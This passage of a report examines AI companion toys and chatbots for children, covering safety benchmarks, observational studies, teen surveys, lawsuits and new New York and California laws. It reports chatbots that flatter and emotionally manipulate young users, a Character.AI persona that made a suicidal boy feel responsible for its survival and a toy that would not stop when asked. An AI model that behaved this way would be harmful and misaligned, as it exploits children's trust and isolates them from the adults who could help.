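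OpenAI has since introduced its separate mode for users under 18, but according to NPR, Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that most of its safeguards failed. For example, it didn't alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, recommended that teenagers not use it. A missing alert can have much the same effect as advice to hide something, since the parents don't find out either way.

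### Scripted tests with simulated children

Human testers are slow, and they word things differently from one another. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers can give to many models and score the same way, often using another model as the judge. Researchers can rerun it whenever a company changes its model, while a consumer group may test only once a year.

*MinorBench* (2025), by Shaun Khoo and colleagues in Singapore, contains 299 questions that a child might ask about subjects such as self-harm, drugs and sex. The researchers asked six models these questions and counted refusals. They also varied the models' hidden instructions, from a general request to be helpful to explicit rules for a chatbot used by children. The models generally refused more often when the instructions were more explicit. Toy companies write such instructions, so their wording can considerably change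 how safe the same model is.

*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues, divides 200 prompts between two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. It grades the quality of a model's refusals from 0 to 5, so a kind explanation can score higher than a curt one. But a benchmark built around refusal can reward the wrong behaviour, such as when a child says that an uncle hurts her and a toy replies that it can't discuss that.

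*SproutBench* (2025) covers more of the issues specific to companions. Its 1,283 prompts span ages 0 to 18 and test for emotional dependence and privacy risks as well as dangerous behaviour. Across 47 models, those that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age-appropriateness. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company that chooses the most interactive model for its toy may get one that is less suitable for children.

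Most of these prompts stand alone, so they can't reveal the gradual weakening that PIRG found in Kumma. *ChildSafe* (2025), a successor by Abhejay Murali and colleagues, uses language models to play children at four stages of development in conversations of several turns. It scores replies on nine aspects of safety, which it weights differently by age. The tested models' weaknesses varied with the simulated child's age, which a single score for all children would hide.

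A language model simulating a 6-year-old types complete sentences, doesn't say "fis" for "fish" and never wanders off in the middle of an answer, as a real child might. Benchmarks also usually test a model by itself, while a child talks to a toy with its own instructions, filters and speech recognition. A strong score for the model may therefore be poor evidence that the toy is safe, and a weak one may exaggerate the danger if the toy's filters work well.

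The four benchmarks' scores also can't be used to rank the models available now, because they were published in 2025 and developers have since replaced the models tested. Liao's 2026 simulations of users in a suicidal crisis cover newer systems, but not toys or young children. A toy may also run on a smaller or older model than the top-scoring one, and many companies don't tell parents which model they use. Murray and colleagues had the Grok and Miko 3 toys but still couldn't establish exactly which models they were running.

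## Children's ordinary use: observation, surveys and lawsuits

To learn how children respond to what a toy says, which product tests can't show, researchers have watched children play, surveyed them and read what they and their parents post online. Lawsuits have also made public some long, previously private conversations between teenagers and chatbots.

### Fourteen children and Gabbo

In spring 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge studied how children aged 3 to 5 played with Curio's soft toy Gabbo, which runs on a language model. *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* describes this as the first study to test an AI toy already on sale with a group of children and their parents. Goodacre and Gibson searched for earlier research and found only seven studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, Spichak reports. They published their results on 13 March 2026, according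 to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026).

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres as they first encountered the toy, focusing on areas with high levels of disadvantage. The researchers then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years staff and held focus groups and workshops with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

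When a 3-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo, "I'm sad," it replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what they should talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) explains that the toy had misheard the boy as saying "you're sad", which makes sense of its reply. An adult who misheard him could have noticed his face or voice, and would probably have asked what he meant. The researchers say the reply may have given him the impression that his sadness was unimportant. Goodacre worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and then get no comfort from either.

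Gabbo was also bad at pretend play. When a 3-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. When a child told it that it was time to go to sleep, it said that it didn't sleep. Both replies are literally true, and the experiments on disclosure give some support to toys that are honest about what they are. But these children were inviting Gabbo into a game, not asking what it was. Gabbo was less literal in a serious conversation, when it claimed to be happy while a child was talking about being sad.

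Gabbo's microphone didn't pick up speech while the toy was talking, so a child who answered too early in a counting game got no response. Several children became visibly frustrated when the toy seemed to ignore them, while others carried on playing.

Children also hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre stressed that this might just show a vivid imagination. When one child said "I love you", the toy replied with a stock reminder about guidelines, which Gibson thinks was an overcorrection. She suggested that it could instead call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She added that such a reply would need testing with families.

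The evidence that toys like this help with language is much weaker than some summaries suggest. In *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, the Childhood Trust, the charity that supported the research, lists language and communication skills among the areas that the toys "can support". The University of Cambridge presents this as the opinion of parents and educators, most of whom thought that AI toys could help children communicate. A single play session can't show whether a child's vocabulary has grown. The toy also tends to ignore interruptions, which might even make it harder for children of this age to learn to take turns in conversation.

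Goodacre and Gibson's recommendations cover almost everyone involved:

- Parents should look into a toy before buying it, play with it alongside the child, and keep it in a shared room.
- Toy makers should test their products with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release.
- Companies that supply language models should give access only to developers who can show that they follow ethical design principles.
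- Regulators should limit how far a toy can affirm friendship with a young child or encourage the child to confide in it, and should require clearer labels and privacy policies.

The observations support some of these proposals better than others. They directly support testing with children, since a script written by adults would probably not include an imaginary present. A parent in the room could also have comforted the boy who said he was sad. The case for limiting talk of friendship depends more on what might happen over months, which the researchers didn't observe. The sample was also only 14 children, so a problem that affected one of them could plausibly affect anywhere from well under 1% to about a third of similar children.

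### Toys that kept talking

Older children were less patient with the same company's toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in October 2025 in which eight children aged 6 to 11 tried Gabbo and two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. The children belonged to a University of Washington group that regularly helps adults design technology, so they were probably more used to criticising gadgets than most children.

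The children had trouble getting the toys to stop. The command to end a conversation was "go to sleep". A boy whom the researchers call Elias tried "go to bed", then asked the toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Other children told a toy to stop playing a song they disliked, and when that failed, they repeated the command louder, shook the toy and banged it.

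Adult testers had found that some toys suggest another game when the user says goodbye, which can look designed to hold children's attention. The children's experience suggests that in some cases the software didn't recognise what they said as a request to stop, which the company could fix by making it accept more phrases. A child would find it hard to tell the two apart, and in both cases the child doesn't control when play ends. One toy also kept sending children to Curio's phone app when they asked for music. Two boys in another group, whose toy also promoted the app, called this "advertising".

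Flattery didn't always win the children over. When Elias told one toy, "I'm smarter than you," it agreed that he was really smart. He called it fake and went on teasing it. The University of Washington quotes Aayushi Dangol, who co-led the study, warning parents that such toys could flatter children excessively or manipulate them into attachment. In these sessions, though, constant agreement seemed to make some of the children think less of the toys. They may have been showing off to each other, and a child alone with a toy might enjoy the compliment more.

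The teasing became harsher as the sessions went on. Children called the toys ugly and dumb and joked about throwing one into the ocean. When a boy called Logan asked a toy whether it was evil, it said that it was fun. He asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and the toy replied, "You got me there." Dangol and colleagues argue that because the toys always stayed friendly, children learned that meanness had no consequences. They ask whether toys could set boundaries or signal discomfort. A toy can set a boundary without claiming to be hurt, as the robot tortoise Shelly did by withdrawing into its shell. It is also unclear how much harm it does to be rude to a plush rocket, since children treated dolls roughly long before dolls could talk.

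The researchers also gave the children unfinished comic strips about things that might go wrong. In one, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and putting it in the bin. Ivy thought it should apologise, left it alone in the playroom and decided to tell it no more secrets. In another strip, a toy forgets the names of a child's friends and asks for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. Sofia accepted the toy's explanation and then questioned the price, as if the toy could give her a discount. These reactions are imagined, but they suggest that some children would hold the toy responsible for its maker's decisions.

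Teenagers' use of companion apps is harder to observe because it happens in private. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead collected 253 chat logs donated by 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. They asked eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology to judge eight excerpts. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or flirting came up, while the experts wanted to know whether the subject kept returning and how long any dependence had lasted. If the experts are right, a long series of harmless-looking exchanges may reveal more about how a teenager is doing than one alarming exchange.

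### What teenagers report in surveys

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed a national sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about "conversational AI" chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarises the results. Of the teenagers who had used a chatbot, 47.1% had had at least one of the 13 kinds of harmful experience the survey asked about. Hinduja (2026) makes clear in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that this figure is a share of chatbot users, although the university's summary describes it in one place as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, gives some of the exact figures. The last column of the table shows each of them multiplied by 60.2%, the share of teenagers who had used a chatbot.

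| What teenagers reported | Share of chatbot users | Approximate share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 13 harmful experiences | 47.1% | 28% |
| A chatbot asked for personal information and made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | 19% |
| They felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot | 23.1% | 14% |
| A chatbot shared false information about them | 17% | 10% |
| They used chatbots for friendship | 60.1% | 36% |
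| They used chatbots for emotional or mental health support | 49.2% | 30% |

A teenager who says she felt "manipulated or pressured" might mean that a character begged her not to log off, or that an app kept urging her to subscribe. It might have happened once or every night. Teenagers can also report only what they noticed, and good manipulation is hard to notice. So the 23% could be too high as an estimate of serious emotional pressure and still miss many teenagers who experienced it.

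Comparison with Pew's survey raises more doubts, because Hinduja and Patchin's respondents seem to use chatbots less often than Pew's yet confide in them far more. Nearly the same share of teenagers had used a chatbot in both surveys (64% in Pew's), but Pew found that 12% of all teenagers had used one for emotional support or advice, less than half the 30% implied by Hinduja and Patchin's figures. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that more than one in four of Pew's teenagers used chatbots daily, while Hinduja and Patchin found that 11.4% did so every day or nearly every day.

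Perhaps the term "conversational AI" made teenagers think of companions and leave out the homework help that makes up much of Pew's daily use. Careless or joking answers are another possibility. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian showed in 2014 that a small number of teenagers who give joke answers can badly distort survey estimates of unusual experiences. For example, if 5% of chatbot users said yes to everything, a harm that 10% had really experienced would appear to affect about 14%. Thirteen-year-olds, boys and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often than others, and the researchers call the pattern for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive. That pattern could be real, or it could come from respondents who weren't taking the questions seriously.

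Pew's survey is therefore the safer guide to how many teenagers turn to chatbots for company or support. Hinduja and Patchin's survey is more useful as evidence that unpleasant experiences are not rare. Even if the true share of users who have felt manipulated or pressured were only a third of what they found, that would be roughly a million American teenagers.

In a third national survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two thirds of those users had never told anyone, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that 92% of the users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers cautioned that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter their users rather than the quality of the advice. The same caution applies to most surveys of companion use, because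 people misled by sycophantic advice are likely to rate it well. The figure on secrecy doesn't show that chatbots asked users to keep the conversations private, since teenagers keep plenty of things from adults without encouragement.

### What teenagers and parents post online

Unlike answers to a survey's set questions, forum posts show what people bring up unprompted. For *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) collected posts written between January 2023 and July 2026 on two Reddit forums for teenagers and six for parents. They used a language model to pick out 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions and sort them by subject, then checked the results against human coding.

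| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums (1,489 posts) | Parents' forums (139 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a companion for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using a companion for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. Parents can notice hours of late-night chatting, and a sexual message stands out when they read the log. But when a daughter vents to a companion about a quarrel with a friend, there is no such sign, so her parents are likely to miss it. The strategies parents described fit this explanation. Parents mostly restricted use (39%) or supervised it (37%), and only 3%, about four posts, described using a companion together with their child.

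Self-selection could produce much the same table. A parent who finds explicit messages on a 13-year-old's phone has a strong reason to ask strangers for advice, while a parent who learns that her son talked to a chatbot about his maths test probably doesn't. So parents may know that their children use chatbots for emotional support but not post about it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question parents and their own children about the same conversations, because the parents and teenagers on these forums almost certainly come from different families.

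The percentages are also shares of posts rather than of people. The researchers found the 1,628 posts by screening about 1.5 million, so roughly one post in a thousand concerned companions. Someone who tries Character.AI for an afternoon and gets bored has little to write about, and a teenager in serious trouble may not post at all.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked specifically for problems. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, most of them presumably written by people with a strong interest in AI. A scoring system favoured posts that combined words for attachment with words for distress, or words for overuse with words for recovery. A language model then identified posts probably written by teenagers and extracted quotations, giving priority to those about dependence, loneliness and difficulty stopping.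 This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

After all that filtering, it would be surprising if the posts did not describe dependence and distress, so they can't show how common either is. They are good evidence of what dependence can be like for those who have it. Users described guilt, a sense of obligation and grief even though they knew that the companion was artificial. Van Straten's experiments had left open whether children who know that a robot has no feelings find it easier to leave, and these posts suggest that for some teenagers the knowledge isn't enough. (Nobody verified their ages. When the researchers compared the model's judgements with human ones on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenagers' matched, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that people had labelled that way.)

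Some of the distress in these posts came from outages, model changes and other decisions by the company. Users experienced these as disruptions to a relationship, though they may have been routine maintenance to the company.

### The end of Moxie

The most complete case of this involved Moxie, a small turquoise robot with an animated face, which the Californian company Embodied sold for about $800, mainly for children aged 5 to 10. It was meant to help them practise social and emotional skills, and it relied on language models that ran on remote servers. In early December 2024, Embodied announced that an investment had fallen through and that it was closing. It warned families that the robots would probably stop working within days and said it couldn't give refunds.

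Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them break the news, written as if it came from the Global Robotics Laboratory, the fictional organisation that sent Moxie to learn about people in the robot's backstory. Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye. Later that month the company released software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots running from a home computer.

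A letter that stays inside the story may well be kind to a 5-year-old, who can say goodbye to a character without understanding how companies are funded. It is harder to defend for a 9-year-old who asks why Moxie has to go, because the true answer is that the company ran out of money. Most children work out the truth about Santa Claus for themselves when they are ready, whereas the timing of Moxie's end depended on an investor.

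The videos show that some children grieved, but not how many or for how long, and parents are more likely to film a child in tears than one who isn't upset. Researchers who were already following a group of Moxie's owners would have had a rare chance to find out how common and how lasting the grief was, because so many children faced losing the same companion at about the same time.

### Conversations that reached the courts

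Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to pass as real people and that they had presented themselves to her son as, among other things, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. He talked most to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the transcripts, when he mentioned suicide, it told him not to hurt himself or leave, and added, "I would die if I lost you." This reply discouraged suicide, but with a false statement that made him responsible for the character's survival. In their last exchange, he said he would come home to it, and it urged him to do so. The model's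 reply fit the romantic story they had been writing, but a person who remembered the earlier conversations might have understood that he was referring to suicide.

Character.AI said it was heartbroken by the death and took users' safety very seriously. Its chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. The company also said that Sewell had used a feature for editing characters' replies and had written the most sexually explicit ones himself. If so, a transcript from such an app doesn't always show what the model generated, and a court would need the company's records to tell which replies had been edited. In court, the company argued that the characters' output was constitutionally protected speech.

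In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are correct, so the ruling was not a finding that Garcia's account was true.

Other families brought similar cases. In a Texas suit from December 2024, a 17-year-old autistic boy had complained to a character that his parents limited his screen time. The character allegedly answered that it could understand why some children kill their parents after years of abuse. The company declined to comment on the litigation and said it was developing a separate model for teenagers. Such a reply sides with the boy against his parents, who were trying to limit his use of the app. This sycophancy is especially dangerous because agreeing with him also cut him off from help.

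In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the conversations caused any of the harm. A trial might also have made public internal documents showing how often characters claimed to be human and what the company knew about it.

A newer case may produce such evidence. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company broke state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. The case is too recent to have produced findings. But unlike in a suit over one death, the states will generally have to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, so they may seek company records about many users.

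### How often, how badly and why

Only the surveys come close to measuring frequency, because their samples are meant to represent teenagers in general. Their figures depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and they don't cover 4-year-olds with talking toys. The Cambridge and Washington researchers observed 22 children in total. Reddit posts and lawsuits come from people who had something to report, so they provide no count of untroubled users for comparison.

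The order is almost the reverse for severity. A survey can count a teenager whom a chatbot annoyed once the same way as one who stopped sleeping. Court documents describe months of conversation and the worst outcomes that anyone has linked to companions. The Cambridge researchers saw comparatively mild incidents, but these involved children far too young to fill in a questionnaire or post about them.

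Cause is the hardest thing to establish from observation, surveys and lawsuits. Observation works best over short periods, because a researcher can see a child's face fall when she hears a sentence. Over longer periods, heavy use might cause unhappiness or result from it. The Garcia case has the same problem, because a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder in the months before his death, and his mother's lawyers could argue that the app had caused or worsened both.

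The timing of a death also does not show whether a chatbot contributed to it. If 12% of American teenagers, about 2.5 million people, use chatbots for emotional support, well over a hundred of them would die by suicide in a year at the ordinary rate for their age, even if the chatbots had no effect. The number would probably be higher, because teenagers in distress are more likely to look for support. The strongest evidence in these cases is therefore what the companion said, such as a reply that turned a boy against his parents, and the fact that he used the app is much weaker evidence.

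None of this evidence shows how a year of use affects a child. The Cambridge and Washington researchers watched each child for only one or two sessions. Each survey of teenagers covered a single point in time, and the posts describe only moments that someone chose to write about. The lawsuits cover many months, but they involve only young people who came to harm, with no comparison group of similar young people who didn't use the app. Hinduja argues that an afternoon with a toy in a laboratory can't show how a year of ordinary play affects a developing child.

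To show this, a study would need to measure children before they get a companion and then compare them with similar children who don't have one. Parents who wanted an AI toy might agree to be randomly assigned to receive it now or a year later. Even then, the company could replace the toy's model halfway through, and no ethics committee would let researchers give children a companion they expected to be manipulative. Experiments with adults have been much shorter than a year. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, with the type of conversation assigned at random. People who used it more ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness could have led them to use it more.

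Longer studies of teenagers are starting. According to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the psychologist Thao Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of how digital interactions affect their relationships, mental health and schoolwork. The team will use data from the teenagers' phones, so it won't have to rely on their memories of what they did. But the study covers digital interactions in general, and it leaves out teenagers without a partner, who may have more reason to turn to an AI companion.

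## Laws and company rules on what a companion may say to a child

Since October 2025, the governors of California and New York have signed five laws that restrict what a companion may say to a child or stop companies from selling it as a toy. Legislators passed these laws without waiting for long-term studies.

| Law | Approach | Children covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Notices and reminders | Mainly users the company knows are under 18 | From 1 January 2026 |
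| S9051B, New York | List of banned features | Under 18 | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 867, California | Ban on chatbot toys | Toys for under-16s | From 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031 |
| S9408A, New York | Ban on chatbot toys | Toys for children aged 12 and under | From 22 February 2027, for five years |
| SB 1119, California | Risk assessment, rules on speech and audits | Under 18 | From 1 July 2027, with first audits due by 1 January 2029 |

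### The features New York bans

Levy reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in speech or writing, so it covers ChatGPT and homework tutors as well as toys and companion apps. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Three concern sexual material, the promotion of self-harm or drugs, and replies that put engagement ahead of safety. The others mostly concern how a companion presents itself and what it does with a child's feelings.

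A companion may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or capable of human emotions. The word "fictional" makes this clause very broad. If a girl tells her toy rabbit "Pretend you're a witch" and it says it lives in a dark forest, the toy is arguably presenting itself as a living character, and the law has no exception for pretend play. A companion also may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, or a position of authority. This rules out "I'm your best friend" and "As your therapist", and perhaps "As your maths teacher".

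The clause on personal opinions and emotional appeals applies even if the child asks for them. If she asks, "Do you like my drawing?", the rabbit can't say it loves the drawing. Another clause bans flattery and sycophancy without defining either. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), banned flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety.

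A companion may respond when a child says she is sad, but it may not ask unprompted whether she is lonely. It also may not use personal or health information that she gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This removes a powerful means of persuasion, because the companion can't remind her tonight that nobody played with her yesterday. The same rule probably also prevents harmless questions, such as how yesterday's spelling test went. A companion may not encourage her to keep their conversations secret, isolate herself or avoid asking suitable adults for help.

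### The deception test, exemptions and penalties

Two of the clauses ban features that are "deceptive as to minors". The law defines this as having the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. New York courts have long used similar words in consumer fraud cases. Under this definition, the state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular child believed the companion. A company can't defend a companion's statement by showing that it wouldn't fool most 10-year-olds.

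But the first of these clauses covers only deception about the companion's nature as a machine without feelings, so it doesn't cover a false promise that a dead goldfish will wake up, or a toy that closes its eyes while its microphone is on. The second lets the attorney general ban other deceptive features by regulation, and these could include hidden recording.

The law exempts customer service, internal business use, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Customer service and research tools qualify only if they can't discuss anything else. A homework tutor that also chats about a child's day would not qualify, and it is unclear whether one limited to algebra counts as "research or technical assistance".

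The law protects only users the company actually knows are minors. But a company can't avoid it by not asking users how old they are, because it must check a user's age before offering the banned features. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, interprets this as shifting the burden towards active age checks. Until the state issues detailed rules, a company may take a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult.

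Only the attorney general can sue. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to pay damages, give up profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms it trained on them. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so if 10,000 children hear the same banned sentence, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $250 million. It is also unclear whether one stray sentence violates the law, because the law bans "design features" that generate such sentences. The ban applies "at any point", so a company can't excuse a lapse by saying it came late in a long conversation.

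### The rabbit's five bedtime sentences

The five sentences that a toy rabbit might say to a six-year-old at bedtime show how these clauses work. California's SB 1119 has similar rules but requires companies only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent such talk.

| What the rabbit says | New York's S9051B | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll be sad all night if you go" | Banned as a claim of emotion and an emotional appeal | Covered as a claim of emotion that discourages a break |
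| "I'm a machine, so I don't get sad" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Your drawing is the best in the world" | Probably banned as flattery | Covered if the praise is excessive for the context |
| "You promised, and I'm disappointed in you" | Banned as a claim of emotion and probably as an emotional appeal | Covers the claimed disappointment but not the blame |
| "Let's keep this between us" | Banned if it refers to their conversations | Covered if it means hiding her use of the toy or a worry about health or safety |

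New York's first draft would have barred chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. The rabbit could not have said "I am a machine" and would have had to say something like "This toy is a machine." Kim's experiment gives the rule some support, since adolescents found a chatbot that avoided "I" less human-like, but that chatbot also had a cooler tone, which may have contributed to the effect.

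The final law may still prohibit some harmless remarks. The rabbit can say "You said you'd brush your teeth" if the girl said so five minutes ago, but if she said so yesterday, it may be using personal information from an earlier session. It might also break the law if it helped her plan a birthday surprise and suggested that she keep their conversation from her father until Saturday. But the law doesn't clearly stop the rabbit from evading the question "Are you recording me?" by answering "I'm a machine, so I don't get sad."

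### Whether the law catches ordinary encouragement

Critics fear that the law will cover much ordinary conversation. The Business Council, a New York business association, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against earlier drafts, that the clause on opinions would apply to an AI tutor that said, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It also argued that mental health tools could no longer ask "How are you feeling?" and that even "How can I help you today?" might be illegal. The last example is far-fetched, since the question isn't about emotions, but it is unclear whether the final text allows the other two.

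The Business Council also complained that a chatbot could break the law even if it disclosed in every conversation that it was an AI. That is still true, and it seems reasonable because children can respond to a plea from something they know is a machine. Levy quotes a more general concern from Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, that several terms are broad or undefined, making it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

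The bill's sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Alex Bores, addressed some of the objections. The final version drops individuals' right to sue and the ban on pronouns, and adds the exemption for research and technical tools. But it keeps the clauses on opinions and feelings, and its ban on flattery is wider than the first draft's. Supporters have mostly defended the law by pointing to serious harm. Hochul argued that no company should offer children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pretend to be their friend, as Gioino (2026) reports in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*. Common Sense Media said that technology companies had used children as "guinea pigs", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. These arguments support strict rules, but they don't address the objection about the tutor's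 compliment.

For schoolwork, the problem seems manageable. A tutor can say, "All three steps are right," which states a fact and tells the child more than "great job" does. Corrections such as "Not quite. What happened to the ten?" are safer still because they contain no opinion, flattery or claimed emotion. "You worked so hard" is riskier if the software has no information about the child's effort.

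The law could do more harm when a child is in distress. Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been hurting herself, and on Tuesday asks it how to cover marks on her arm. If the chatbot can't use what she said on Monday, it might treat this as a question about make-up. New York's memory clause has no exception for safety, whereas SB 1119 allows a chatbot to remember information needed to keep a child safe. The attorney general is unlikely to sue a company for recognising that a child is in danger, but a cautious company might still prevent its chatbot from using what a child told it earlier.

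### California's notices and reminders

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places far fewer limits on what companions may say and mainly regulates what companies must tell children about them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) summarises its requirements. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the company must display a clear notice that it isn't. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and it must remind the child of this and suggest a break at least every three hours.

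SB 243 also requires a procedure for conversations about suicide and "reasonable measures" to keep sexual material from minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Notices are easy to provide and check, and they don't stop a tutor from praising a child. But a 5-year-old who plays with a toy for 40 minutes will never hear the three-hour reminder. Van Straten's experiment offers little support for reminders this rare. SB 243 also allows a companion to say that it missed the child, as long as the company gives the notices. New York's own notice law has been in force since November 2025, and the Business Council wanted the state to see how it worked before adding stricter rules.

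SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards minors, but the old duties could end six months before the new ones start on 1 July 2027. Most Californian laws start on 1 January of the following year, as GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) explains, and the section that removes the old duties sets no later date. During those six months, companies might have no specific duty under these laws to remind a child to take a break, although the general notice and the suicide procedure would remain.

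### Risk assessments and audits

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the harm it could do to children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. A company that tests its chatbot only on public benchmarks must justify that choice.

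The law also sets default limits that only a parent can change. The chatbot can't use information from one conversation in the next, with some exceptions, and it can't send push notifications. Children can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. These limits work even if a filter fails to recognise a manipulative sentence.

Some of its rules on speech describe pressure more precisely than New York's do. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. They must also take reasonable measures to stop it from presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going, as a toy would if it asked for $4.99 to remain her friend.

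If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child quick access to a crisis helpline. It doesn't have to alert a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which matters when a child confides in a chatbot because she is afraid of someone at home.

Each company must have an independent auditor check its compliance by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the auditor examines whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and how it has tested its safeguards. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so an audit could miss problems that a consumer group would quickly find by doing so. The company must give the attorney general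 a summary of the audit and publish a shorter one, but the full report can remain private.

SB 1119 covers severe emotional harm that a company could foresee in "a reasonable child", whereas New York's deception test includes credulous children. Under SB 1119, a company might conclude that a reasonable child would soon get over one sad goodbye, and rate it as a low risk in its assessment. The separate rule against claims of emotion would still apply.

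Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119 because it combined strong protections with access to useful tools. The California law gives companies more room than New York's to decide how to comply. It also exposes them to more lawsuits, because both public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

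### Bans on chatbot toys

Both states also banned chatbots from toys for several years. California's ban, the text of which is in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 until 1 January 2031. Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 1119. An earlier version covered toys for anyone under 18.

Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It takes effect on the 90th day afterwards, so it won't cover sales before Christmas. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for children aged 12 or under. That definition takes account of packaging, advertising and how people usually see the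 product, so labelling a toy "16+" may not exempt it.

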